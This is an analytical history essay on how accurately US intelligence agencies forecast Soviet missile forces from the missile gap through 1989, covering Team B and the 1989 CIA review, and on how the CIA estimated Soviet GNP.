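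The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, flew well but was extremely awkward to deploy. It was about twice the size of the early American ICBMs and used supercooled fuel that crews could not store on board. The Soviet Union therefore set up only four launchers and decided to wait for the next model.

Caution and Soviet boasting also pushed the estimates up. Garthoff explains that intelligence officers thought underestimating the threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only lead to excessive military preparations. In November 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that one factory had produced more than 250 missiles in the past year, and analysts could not simply assume that he was lying. In January 1960 he said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the agencies believed. The CIA pressed the military services to justify their higher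 figures, but in many cases they could not, and that May the agencies accepted Khrushchev's number as substantially correct.

### The dissents

The services disagreed about the February 1960 forecast, but less about the near future than their later reputations suggest:

| ICBMs on launchers | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
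| Later count | 4 | 36 | 209 |

Army and Navy intelligence favoured the low end of the 1961 range, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force favoured the high end. The Army and Navy were closer, but their figure of 140 was still 35 times the actual number. In this case no agency had the right answer, so a policymaker could not have found it in the footnotes.

The disagreement widened as the forecasts reached further ahead. The Air Force believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and in June 1961 it forecast up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. The Army and Navy consistently gave lower numbers than the CIA and were more accurate. They may have read the evidence better, but they also competed with the Air Force for money and had an interest in lower estimates of the missile threat.

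In at least one dispute, the two sides interpreted the same evidence differently. The Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that Moscow was already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected that the missile still had unsolved problems.

The U-2 could have settled the argument earlier, but on 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph several targets, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, then the country's only operational ICBM base. The flights stopped, and photographic satellites replaced them over the following winter. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had meanwhile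 reported that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff. The agencies cut their estimate drastically that September, which ended the missile gap.

While the agencies overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, they expected far too few missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. They reached the figure of 250 launchers in much the same way, by calculating what Moscow would need to be fairly sure of destroying Western air bases and unprotected missile sites within range. Soviet planners evidently wanted much more. Garthoff calls the mistake "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an opponent sees things as you do. American estimators considered Europe a secondary theatre, but Soviet planners faced American and NATO nuclear forces near their borders.

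The two errors partly cancel out in the total. The February 1960 forecasts for mid-1963 add up to between 600 and 700 launchers of all these ranges. The Soviet Union had about 800 that year, including far more for the shorter-range missiles than forecast.

### The missed build-up of the 1960s

Satellite photographs greatly improved short-term forecasts, because a missile site takes many months to build and analysts could watch the work. As new sites appeared, they raised their forecast for the shorter-range missiles to 350–450 in September 1961, 550–650 in July 1962 and 700–750 in March 1963. The last range was correct, but by then the Soviet Union had finished about 600 launchers and was working on another 75, so the analysts were mostly counting launchers already built or under construction.

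The agencies' October 1963 forecast of Soviet ICBM numbers was accurate for the next two years but wrong after that. Photographs could not show sites that Moscow had not yet decided to build. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. In 1965 they expected it to have no more than 1,000 even in 1975.

The analysts were still filling the gap in the evidence by assuming what forces the Soviet Union would require, but they had changed the assumption. In the 1950s they had generally supposed that Moscow would build enough weapons to attack American nuclear forces. Now they supposed that it would be content with "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred well-protected missiles could provide. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers,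 and they repeated this judgment for four more years.

Garthoff finds the estimators' reluctance hard to understand, and his objection is strong. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet it had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Soviet leaders had the same reasons to want spare missiles, and they wanted to be seen as equals. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says the estimators failed because they did not recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force.

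The 1964 forecast is partly excusable because the agencies issued it on 8 October, six days before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. He had paid for missiles partly by cutting conventional forces, and the new leaders expanded both. But the agencies kept forecasting too few ICBMs in 1965 and 1966, when they knew about the change of leadership and could see that the force was growing.

This time, the Air Force's habit of predicting higher numbers brought it closer to the truth. Its 1964 dissent forecast 600 to 900 ICBMs for mid-1970, which was still much too low, and in 1966 it argued that Moscow wanted at least as many weapons as the United States. That was a good judgment, but it is weak evidence of skill. Anyone who always forecasts a larger force will look perceptive once the force grows, and the Air Force had said much the same when the Soviet Union had four launchers.

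By November 1970 the agencies were more cautious and described several possible future forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 ICBMs. Garthoff considers this range too wide to be much use. Its low end was below the 1,371 launchers that the same estimate listed as already operational. The eventual number, 1,601, fell inside the range, but the SALT I agreement of 1972 had capped it. The agreement also makes the earlier forecasts for 1975 and 1976 harder to score, since without it the Soviet Union might have kept building and made those forecasts look even worse.

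According to the CIA commentary, the errors of the 1960s were about the same size in launchers as those of the missile gap, but much smaller as a share of the Soviet force. The 1960 missile gap forecast of up to 700 ICBMs was too high by 491, an error more than twice the size of the actual force. The top of the 1964 range was too low by 671, or about half the actual force. The 1960 forecast covered about three years and the 1964 forecast nearly six.

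If Helene Boatner was right that the American response to the missile gap spurred the Soviet build-up, the early overestimates helped cause the later underestimates. The timing is consistent with this, since the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. But it is also consistent with a Soviet reaction to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Moscow had to back down while its nuclear forces were weaker, or simply with the change of Soviet leaders in 1964. Garthoff does not try to measure the effect of American actions, but he criticizes the estimators for almost never considering it and for treating Soviet plans as fixed. If Soviet plans did depend on what the United States did, a reviewer should not count the overestimates and the underestimates as independent mistakes.

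### Wohlstetter's count

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought this story of action and reaction was largely a myth. In two 1974 articles in the journal *Foreign Policy*, he attacked the common belief that the United States regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and then built up its own in response. He compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress in their annual reports since 1962 with the numbers of missiles and bombers that the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the forecasts were ranges, so he checked the low end, the middle and the high end separately.

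Albert Wohlstetter's 1974 article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" compared 51 forecasts with the actual numbers. The actual number was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and above the high end in 42. If the errors had been random, about half of the results should have fallen below the middle. His count refuted the claim that Washington always overestimated, and it added to the pressure for the outside review by Team B in 1976. The national estimates that the CIA released in the 1990s support his finding for ICBMs, since the agreed forecasts from 1963 to 1966 were all too low for the later years.

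Critics objected to Wohlstetter's starting date of 1962. The forecasts of that year were among the first that the agencies made after satellites had ended belief in a missile gap, so his count leaves out the worst overestimates. The choice of years matters because, in the table at the start of this section, every ICBM forecast from 1957 to 1961 was too high and every one from 1963 to 1966 was too low. Wohlstetter had a practical reason to begin in 1962, since Robert McNamara's reports to Congress gave him a regular series, but that did not make the series representative.

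The result also depends on which weapons are counted. Adding medium-range missiles would have strengthened his case, because the agencies underestimated them even during the missile gap. Adding missile defences would have weakened it, because in the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 interceptor launchers. It had built a system only around Moscow when treaties in 1972 and 1974 limited it to 100 launchers.

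Most of the ICBM forecasts depend on the same belief, that Moscow would settle for a smaller force than Washington's, so the 51 forecasts are not 51 independent tests. The count is strong evidence that forecasters kept this mistaken belief for years, even as the Soviet force grew larger than they had forecast. It is much weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate, and would have been a poor reason to raise the next forecast of a different weapon.

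## Three reviews of the strategic estimates, 1976 to 1989

Once SALT I had capped the number of Soviet missile launchers, the agencies' forecasts of that number soon became accurate. But the Soviet Union could still put better missiles on the launchers, so the harder question was now how fast it would modernize. Three groups reviewed the annual estimates of Soviet strategic forces between 1976 and 1989:

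| Review | Reviewers | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, February 1976 | Three in-house reviewers | Good on weapons already in testing, too low on ICBMs, too high on missile defence |
| Team B, December 1976 | Ten specialists from outside the agencies | Persistent underestimation of Soviet aims and efforts |
| *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, April 1989 | CIA analysts | Persistent overestimation of the pace of modernization |

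The agencies had missed the ICBM build-up of the 1960s, and that failure still influenced the reviewers in 1976. The forecasts of modernization were already too high by then, but nobody could be sure of that until years later.

### The in-house review

Robert Hewitt, John Ashton and John Milligan examined the strategic estimates of 1966 to 1975. They judged the estimates most favourably on new weapons. Once the Soviet Union began testing a weapon, the agencies usually worked out its main features and purpose well before it entered service. Garthoff later chose their conclusions for a collection of declassified documents.

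There were exceptions. Analysts thought one submarine-launched missile could fly at most 3,500 nautical miles, until it flew 4,200 in late 1972. They had misjudged how much of its fuel capacity the Soviets were using in tests. They also argued for years about weapons that seemed built for one job but might do a more dangerous one. The Backfire, for example, was a medium bomber suited to targets in Europe and Asia, but it might have been able to reach the United States.

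The three reviewers thought the agencies had missed the scale of the Soviet ICBM build-up because they overrated the obstacles to catching up with the United States and underrated the political and military pressure in Moscow to keep building. The reviewers attributed the second error partly to the agencies' doubt that going far beyond equality would have much military value.

The agencies had made the opposite mistake on missile defence. They knew that the system around Moscow had serious weaknesses. Because the Soviet Union had deployed expensive and flawed defences before, they still expected it to build more of this system, which was a reasonable inference but a wrong one.

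For the most recent years, the reviewers found no discernible problem with forecasts of force levels. They credited this partly to SALT and partly to the agencies' decision in 1970 to describe several possible future forces instead of a single range. Both changes made the forecasts easier to get right. Under a treaty limit, forecasting the number of launchers largely means predicting that the other side will comply.

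The same paper contains early signs of the next error. The reviewers noticed that some of the forces projected in 1972 were more ambitious than the modernization then in progress. The agencies had expected Soviet missiles to become accurate sooner than they did, and had predicted advances that had not appeared, such as submarines quiet enough to trail American ones undetected. But they had also forecast too few warheads and had not foreseen how much more weight the new missiles would carry. With errors in both directions, the reviewers did not conclude that forecasts of modernization were generally too high.

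Ten months before Team B reported, in-house reviewers conceded one of its main points, that the estimates of the 1960s had not conveyed how determined Moscow was to build a large force that could fight a war.

### What Team B set out to show

Team B began with the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that a second group analyse the evidence on Soviet strategic forces in competition with the agencies. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine the estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated its proposal in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. This account comes from *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), a report by the Senate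 Select Committee on Intelligence subcommittee that investigated the exercise.

There were three B Teams. Two studied technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, usually the one meant by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard professor, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, Paul Wolfowitz and several generals. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that the team first met on 18 August. Its members had twelve weeks or less to read the evidence and write their report.

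The team's mandate, according to its report, which the CIA issued as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates suggested. If so, the team was also to explain why the estimates were unsatisfactory. The report states that the organizers deliberately chose members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

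The test was one-sided because nobody asked the team whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were *less* ambitious than the estimates suggested. The evidence was so ambiguous that able people could probably have made a good case either way.

### The charge of mirror-imaging

The team mainly accused analysts of "mirror-imaging", the same habit that Garthoff blames for the low forecasts of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. The team argued that satellites and listening posts produced excellent evidence about what the Soviets were building, but almost none about why. Analysts had to assume some purpose to interpret the evidence, and if they did not study Soviet purposes directly, they would unconsciously assume American ones.

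According to Team B, Americans saw war as abnormal and nuclear war as suicide, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. The team thought Soviet history and military writings showed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear forces as one of many tools for gaining power, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and wanted the greatest superiority they could get.

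The first half of this argument is good. It fits the low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s, which rested largely on the agencies' own idea of what deterrence required. But showing that analysts wrongly attributed American motives to the Soviets does not show what the Soviet motives were. Team B relied heavily on military doctrine to infer them. Doctrine is weaker evidence of what political leaders would risk, because officers in any country are likely to write about how to win a war when their job is to plan for one.

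The team also used the agencies' past record, arguing that a reader could find the causes of the worst errors only by following the estimates on a subject over many years. That was sound advice, and the CIA's own analysts gave much the same advice in 1989. But the team's history of the estimates began in 1962, as Wohlstetter's count had, so it left out the missile gap. The team concluded that the agencies had played down Soviet efforts in every field it examined, including research on missile defence, though Hewitt, Ashton and Milligan had just reported that the agencies expected more missile defence than the Soviets built.

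### Team B's own forecasts

Team B can be held to the standard it applied to others, because it made forecasts too. The outcomes in this table come mainly from Garthoff:

| Team B's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| A mobile missile defence system | The Soviet Union never fielded one |
| The SS-16, a mobile ICBM, might not remain a small programme | The Soviet Union deployed none |
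| The SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile, might become an ICBM | The Soviet Union converted none |
| The civilian economy would not restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future | The CIA later found that growth in military spending had slowed |
| The threat might reach a peak between 1980 and 1983 | No Soviet attack or ultimatum came, and from 1981 Soviet intelligence was on alert for an American surprise attack |

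Garthoff considers virtually all of the team's criticisms of the estimates wrong. He also points out that when the agencies found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to track submarines without sound, the team treated the lack of evidence as a cause for concern, reasoning that would lead anyone to see a threat whatever the evidence.

Garthoff had worked on the estimates himself, so he is not a neutral judge, and his list concentrates on the team's failures. Some of the team's statements are also hard to score, because it wrote of "the possibility" of a peak in the threat and of superiority that Soviet leaders "may well expect" within ten years. Kent's colleagues had the same trouble with "serious possibility". The Backfire forecast is the clearest test because it has a number and a date, and the number was more than twice the actual figure.

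### The quarrel over the exercise

The Senate subcommittee accepted that outsiders should review the estimates. It thought the two technical teams had been useful because they and the agencies' analysts had learned from each other. It was more critical of the team on Soviet objectives, whose membership it thought had predetermined the result. That team had also spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to the new one.

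The subcommittee also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. It rejected a press claim that the challenge had completely reversed the 1976 estimate.

Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the normal procedure already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department. These facts weaken the claim that a complacent civilian agency shut out the military, but they do not show that the agencies' shared assumptions were right. In the 1960s, most of the agencies had been wrong together.

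Two other senators defended the team. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimators, because the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He suggested that a similar team in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. This fairly answers the complaint about membership, provided that readers treat the team's findings as a case for one side. But a team of missile-gap sceptics would also have had to show that its own forecasts were better.

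Malcolm Wallop objected that the subcommittee had refused to say which side's estimates were correct. He wrote that nobody could judge the quality of the two arguments without asking which was closer to the truth. Moynihan similarly proposed judging each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained recent events. This standard favoured Team B in February 1978, because the agencies had missed the recent build-up, but it no longer did so ten years later.

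Another defence, *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, appeared ten years after the exercise. It presents the episode as part of American leaders' move away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side can survive a nuclear war. Even if Team B contributed to that move, its report could still have been wrong.

### What the CIA found in 1989

Analysts in the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence finished the third review in April 1989. Unlike the 1976 reviewers, they could check ten-year forecasts against what happened in most or all of those years. In the summary that Garthoff reprints, they describe the pace of modernization as the hardest aspect of Soviet strategic forces to forecast.

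In 1975 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would replace over 90 percent of its long-range missiles and bombers by 1985. It replaced under 60 percent (56 percent, according to a chart in the paper). The forecast for heavy bombers was the furthest off. Garthoff, who used the full 1989 paper, reports that the agencies expected the Soviets to replace 94 percent of the old bombers by 1985. The Soviets replaced about 15 percent, with newer versions of the Bear. A new heavy bomber that the agencies had once forecast for 1978 arrived in 1988.

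The 1975 estimate was typical. Every estimate published from 1974 through 1986 substantially overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernize. The error affected every alternative force in those estimates, whether analysts assumed a high, moderate or low level of Soviet effort. The alternatives were supposed to cover the uncertainty, but they all shared the same wrong assumption.

The forecasts barely changed as the evidence accumulated. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, the estimate published in 1985, predicted that the Soviet Union would replace nearly all of its intercontinental forces by the mid-1990s. By early 1989 more than a third of that period had passed, and only about 10 percent of the ICBM force was new. The pace of replacement could vary, but the Soviets would have needed to speed up sharply to meet the forecast. In December 1988 the CIA was still predicting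 extensive modernization of every part of the force by the late 1990s.

The reviewers split the error into two parts. The agencies had expected the Soviets to bring new weapons into service earlier than they did, and then to deploy them faster than they did. The agencies had predicted 17 weapon systems since 1970, 10 of them too early, six accurately and one too late.

If each of the 11 misses had been equally likely to be early or late, the probability of at least 10 being early would be 12 in 2,048, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the misses were independent, but they were not, because the same analysts had made many of the forecasts with the same methods. The list also includes only weapons that the agencies had predicted, so it omits any that surprised them.

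The reviewers gave three reasons for the early dates. Analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, the Soviets had slowed some programmes to stay within arms control limits, and some programmes had run into serious and expensive technical trouble.

Analysts overestimated the pace of deployment mainly because they used the rapid missile build-up of the late 1960s as their guide, and the Soviets never came near that pace again. When analysts expected a successor too soon after a weapon entered service, they also sometimes assumed that the Soviets would deploy the first weapon quickly and then withdraw it quickly, so one mistaken date could speed up the forecast for both weapons.

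### When two errors cancel

Between 1970 and 1977 the agencies' high and low forecasts of total Soviet warheads bracketed the actual number. In the early 1970s they did so because the agencies correctly predicted how many warheads the new ICBMs would carry and how fast the Soviets would deploy them. In the mid-1970s they did so by luck, because two errors offset each other. The agencies forecast only about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviets eventually deployed, but they also expected the Soviets to introduce new missiles with several warheads much faster than they did.

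Suppose analysts forecast that a navy will have 200 new missiles with three warheads each, and it actually has 100 with six each. The forecast and actual totals are both 600 warheads, although the forecast is wrong by a factor of two on both the number of missiles and the number of warheads per missile. If the analysts later correct only the number of warheads per missile, their next forecast will be 1,200 warheads, twice the actual total.

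Something similar may have happened to the real forecasts. Garthoff reports that each year from 1978 through 1985, the Soviets deployed fewer warheads than even the lowest forecast. But the agencies also stopped assuming that the limits in the 1979 SALT II treaty would hold after the United States failed to ratify it, which raised their forecasts further.

The 1989 reviewers recommended that the agencies review past forecasts in every annual estimate and compare the latest forecast with all those of the previous ten years. Analysts who looked only at the previous year's forecast would make small adjustments and could miss a trend in their errors. The reviewers also wanted high and low forecasts to describe specific political, economic or military developments, not just more or less effort, as earlier ones had. They noted that analysts had given economic difficulty little weight, whereas Team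 B had attacked the estimates for suggesting that economic limits might matter.

### Why a dozen misses can count as one

Like the 51 forecasts that Wohlstetter counted, the annual estimates from 1974 to 1986 were not independent tests. Two ten-year forecasts made a year apart cover nine of the same years, and analysts usually started from the previous forecast. If they misjudged in 1975 how fast Soviet factories and crews would work, they were likely to make a similar error in 1976.

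Statisticians can allow for this with an effective number of observations. Suppose there are n estimates whose errors all have the same variance, and that the correlation between any two errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that one error gives no information about another, and a correlation of 1 means that they move together exactly. The variance of the average error is then

variance of one error × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

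For m independent estimates, it would be the variance of one error divided by m. Setting the two expressions equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With twelve estimates and r = 0.9, the denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.9 = 10.9, and 12 divided by 10.9 is about 1.1. The dozen estimates carry about as much information on the agencies' average error as one independent estimate. The result depends heavily on r:

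| Correlation between errors | Independent estimates that twelve are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Adding more years would hardly help, because m approaches 1/r as n grows. At a correlation of 0.9, even a thousand annual estimates would be equivalent to only about 1.11 independent ones.

Nobody has measured the correlation for this series, and 0.9 is only an illustration. The formula also gives every pair of estimates the same correlation, although the estimates of 1974 and 1986 surely had less in common than those of 1974 and 1975. Even so, the run of overestimates is strong evidence of one mistaken belief about Soviet deployment but weak evidence that American intelligence exaggerates in general.

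The formula does not settle how well the agencies learned from experience. Each new estimate gave them another chance to notice that the expected weapons had not arrived, so on that question, repeating the forecast a dozen times is much worse than making it once.

### Did the lesson of 1976 cause the later errors?

The order of events suggests that the agencies overcorrected after two groups told them in 1976 that they had underrated the Soviet build-up, and that their forecasts were therefore too high for the next ten years.

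The overestimates of modernization began in 1974, and the agencies made the 90 percent forecast in 1975, before either review, so the reviews could not have started the overestimates. The 1989 reviewers blamed extrapolation from the late 1960s and did not blame Team B or the in-house paper in their summary.

The case of missile accuracy is less clear. From 1977 to 1980 the agencies overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, as one of the two technical B Teams had done. Garthoff allows that the agencies may have been partly overcompensating for earlier low estimates, but he attributes the change mainly to new evidence. In late 1977 and early 1978, improved versions of two Soviet missiles seemed to do better in tests than analysts had expected.

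Analysts may well have overlearned a lesson from missing the Soviet ICBM build-up, but they had done so before anyone wrote the lesson down in 1976. They had known about the miss since the late 1960s, without needing a formal review. When they later had to guess how fast the Soviets would deploy new missiles, they treated the build-up that had embarrassed them as normal Soviet behaviour and used it as their model.

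The 1976 reviews may also have prolonged the error. An analyst who wanted to lower the forecasts in 1978 would have had to argue against a recent and very public charge that the agencies' forecasts were always too low. It is plausible that this deterred analysts, but the published documents do not show that anyone held back for this reason. Drafts of the estimates from those years might contain such evidence.

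### The check against Soviet records

The 1989 reviewers compared old American estimates with newer ones. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet documents from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers include missile numbers, test results and the strength of the silos.

His main subject is the "window of vulnerability". In the late 1970s many Americans feared that Soviet ICBMs would soon be able to destroy nearly all of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the core of the American ICBM force, in their silos. The answer depended largely on accuracy. The usual measure is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile:

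| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First ICBMs with separately aimed warheads, from 1974 | 470 m, then about 400 m after 1976 | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The Soviet Union did not deploy ICBMs with an accuracy of 220 metres until 1988. The test flights Podvig cites covered about 6,300 kilometres, and a missile aimed at an American silo would have had to travel 8,000 to 9,000. Accuracy usually gets worse with distance, so the missiles may have been less accurate at that range than they were in the tests.

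These differences matter more than they may seem to, because the chance of destroying a silo depends on the square of the accuracy. The standard simple formula for one warhead's chance is 1 − 0.5^((L/A)²), where L is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and A is the accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 300 metres. A missile with an accuracy of 250 metres has a 63 percent chance, and two such warheads have an 86 percent chance. At 400 metres, the chances fall to 32 and 54 percent. If two warheads are aimed at each of 1,000 silos, about 140 silos survive in the first case and about 460 in the second, even if every Soviet missile works.

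In 1981 the agencies judged that the Soviet force, using two warheads per silo, could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force and could destroy about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Podvig calculates from the Soviet data that that force barely reached the 75 to 80 percent level in 1991.

Garthoff, relying largely on the 1989 paper, writes that the estimates of the early 1970s tended to understate the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Podvig's data show the opposite for the ICBMs that entered service from 1974. Even the consensus that Team B's colleagues attacked as complacent had overstated their accuracy. A review that checks earlier estimates against later ones can therefore repeat errors in the later estimates.

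The Soviet plans also show a limit to growth. Around 1970, officials decided to increase the number of ICBM warheads to between 6,200 and 6,500 by the early 1980s and then hold it there. In 1981 and 1982, the American agencies extended the upward trend and forecast about 10,000 by 1988.

Podvig concludes that the Soviets mainly wanted a force that could survive an attack and strike back. They hardened their silos, built missiles that crews could launch after nearby nuclear explosions, and spent heavily on mobile missiles and early warning. They also considered guided warheads, which would have been much more accurate, but did not deploy them in the late 1970s or early 1980s.

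This is good evidence against a plan for a surprise attack. It is weaker evidence on whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a war that had already started, because a force that can survive an attack is useful for fighting as well as for deterrence. The documents also come from one official's collection, which has more technical data than evidence of the leaders' private views. Podvig relies partly on interviews with Soviet officers that support the same conclusion, but the officers gave them after the Cold War, when they had reasons to describe their plans as defensive.

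These records partly support Team B. It had criticized the agencies for treating Soviet programmes as reactions to American ones, and Podvig finds that the build-up owed more to pressures inside the Soviet system. Moscow approved three ICBMs with multiple warheads largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. In the mid-1970s it also planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s by 1985, so the team had some reason to be interested in that missile. But the Soviets found the missile unsatisfactory and gave it up in the SALT II negotiations. Team B had also described a Soviet drive for world domination, which is a very different explanation from pressure by design bureaus.

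The team still has defenders. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy republished excerpts under the title of the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976). The introduction argues that the official estimates had become "divorced from reality" and that some of the same analytical faults, including mirror-imaging, still damage American assessments. That may be true of mirror-imaging, since it is an easy mistake to make about any adversary. But the editors do not compare the team's forecasts with what happened. Their excerpts include the warning of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983, but omit the team's statement that its members were chosen for their sombre views.

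## The size and growth of the Soviet economy

Satellite photographs eventually showed how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had built by 1970, but its gross national product (GNP) could not be observed directly. Reviewers therefore judged the CIA's estimates of Soviet GNP by examining the method, comparing the results with other people's, or rereading what the analysts had written. Most concluded that the CIA had tracked the slowdown in Soviet growth well but had probably overstated the size of the economy. Later measurements suggest that its figure was too high by about a fifth to a third, a smaller error than the factor of three that its best-known critic alleged in 1991.

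### How the CIA measured growth

Nobody can add tonnes of steel to haircuts without giving each a price. Prices in a market economy reflect, at least roughly, what goods cost to make. Soviet officials set prices by decree, and their growth statistics ran too high. Abram Bergson, an American economist, began working on these problems in the 1940s, and CIA economists took up his approach in the early 1950s. They described the mature version in a secret paper of 1987, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Economy* folder. It had three steps:

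1. They drew up accounts for one base year, eventually 1982, showing what households and the state earned and spent.
2. They replaced official prices with "factor costs", meaning the cost of the labour and capital that went into each product. They subtracted sales taxes, which fell mostly on consumer goods, and added subsidies, which went mostly to food and services such as housing. They also replaced recorded profits with a uniform 12 percent return on capital.
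3. For other years, they tracked physical output in each sector, such as tonnes of coal, and weighted each sector's growth by its share of base-year GNP.

Suppose industry makes up 60 percent of GNP and grows 3 percent, agriculture makes up 20 percent and shrinks 1 percent, and everything else grows 2 percent. GNP then grows 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 2 percent.

The first step was slow work. Former CIA economist Noren recalls in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that analysts searched Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers for scraps of data. The third step kept out a common form of hidden inflation. A Soviet factory could introduce a slightly improved product at a much higher price, and official statisticians would treat the whole price increase as extra output. CIA analysts mostly counted the products themselves instead.

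| Period | CIA estimate of annual GNP growth | Official Soviet growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 1966–70 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| 1971–75 | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 1976–80 | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 1981–85 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The official Soviet growth series leaves out most services. When the CIA's analysts also excluded those services from their estimates, the official growth rates were still 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points a year higher. But growth fell by more than half in both series after the late 1960s.

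Some of the gap could have existed even if Soviet statisticians had been honest, because measured growth depends on which year's prices they use. Greenslade's *Rubles Versus Dollars*, a CIA article from the early 1960s, cites calculations that Soviet output between 1928 and 1937 nearly doubled at 1926–27 prices but rose by only half at 1937 prices. Industrializing countries increase production fastest in goods that are becoming cheaper, such as machines, and old prices give those goods more weight.

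*A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) gives a more extreme American example. US machinery output grew more than fifteenfold between 1899 and 1939 at 1899 prices, but only doubled at 1939 prices. The Soviet official series used older prices than the CIA did, so it would usually have shown faster growth in any case.

Counting products can also mislead, because 100,000 tractors all count as output even if farms can't use them. A count can also miss improvements in quality, which would make growth look too slow. Most of the counts came from Soviet sources, and managers had reasons to exaggerate. If they exaggerated by the same proportion every year, the CIA's growth rates would still have been right, but its estimate of total output would have been too high.

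### Dollars, rubles and the mean of the two

American officials also wanted to know how the Soviet economy compared with their own. The answer depends on whose prices the analyst uses, as an invented example with two goods shows:

| | US output | Soviet output | US price | Soviet price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 30 | $1 | 3 rubles |
| Grain | 100 | 90 | $3 | 1 ruble |

At American prices, US output is worth $400 and Soviet output $300, so the Soviet economy is 75 percent as large as the American one. At Soviet prices, US output is worth 400 rubles and Soviet output 180, so the ratio is 45 percent. The geometric mean of the two ratios (the square root of their product) is about 58 percent.

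The two ratios can differ without any error in calculation, because each country makes relatively more of the goods that are cheap at home, so its output looks larger at the other's prices. Economists call this the index number problem, and it affects any comparison of two countries that produce different mixes of goods. In Greenslade's account, the gap between the two ratios was about as large for Italy and the United States as for the Soviet Union and the United States, so artificial Soviet prices could not be the main cause of the gap.

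Greenslade thought each ratio showed how the two economies would compare if one country adopted the other's mix of goods. If the United States switched to the Soviet mix of three units of grain for every machine, at unchanged American costs, its $400 would buy 40 machines and 120 units of grain, and actual Soviet output would be 75 percent of that. If the Soviet Union switched to the American mix at unchanged Soviet costs, it could make 45 of each good, or 45 percent of American output. The mean of 58 percent would be right if both countries moved to a mix in between, with about 1.7 units of grain for each machine. In reality costs would change as factories and farms switched, so he called the two ratios "equally incorrect" and the mean a rough but useful guide to overall size.

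The agency normally quoted only the mean. Morris Bornstein, an economist who had guided its work on the comparison in the mid-1950s, gave Congress all three figures in 1959. They showed Soviet output in 1955 as a share of American output:

| | At ruble prices | At dollar prices | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 20.8% | 39.0% | 28.5% |
| Investment | 48.8% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| Defence | 75.3% | 94.3% | 84.3% |
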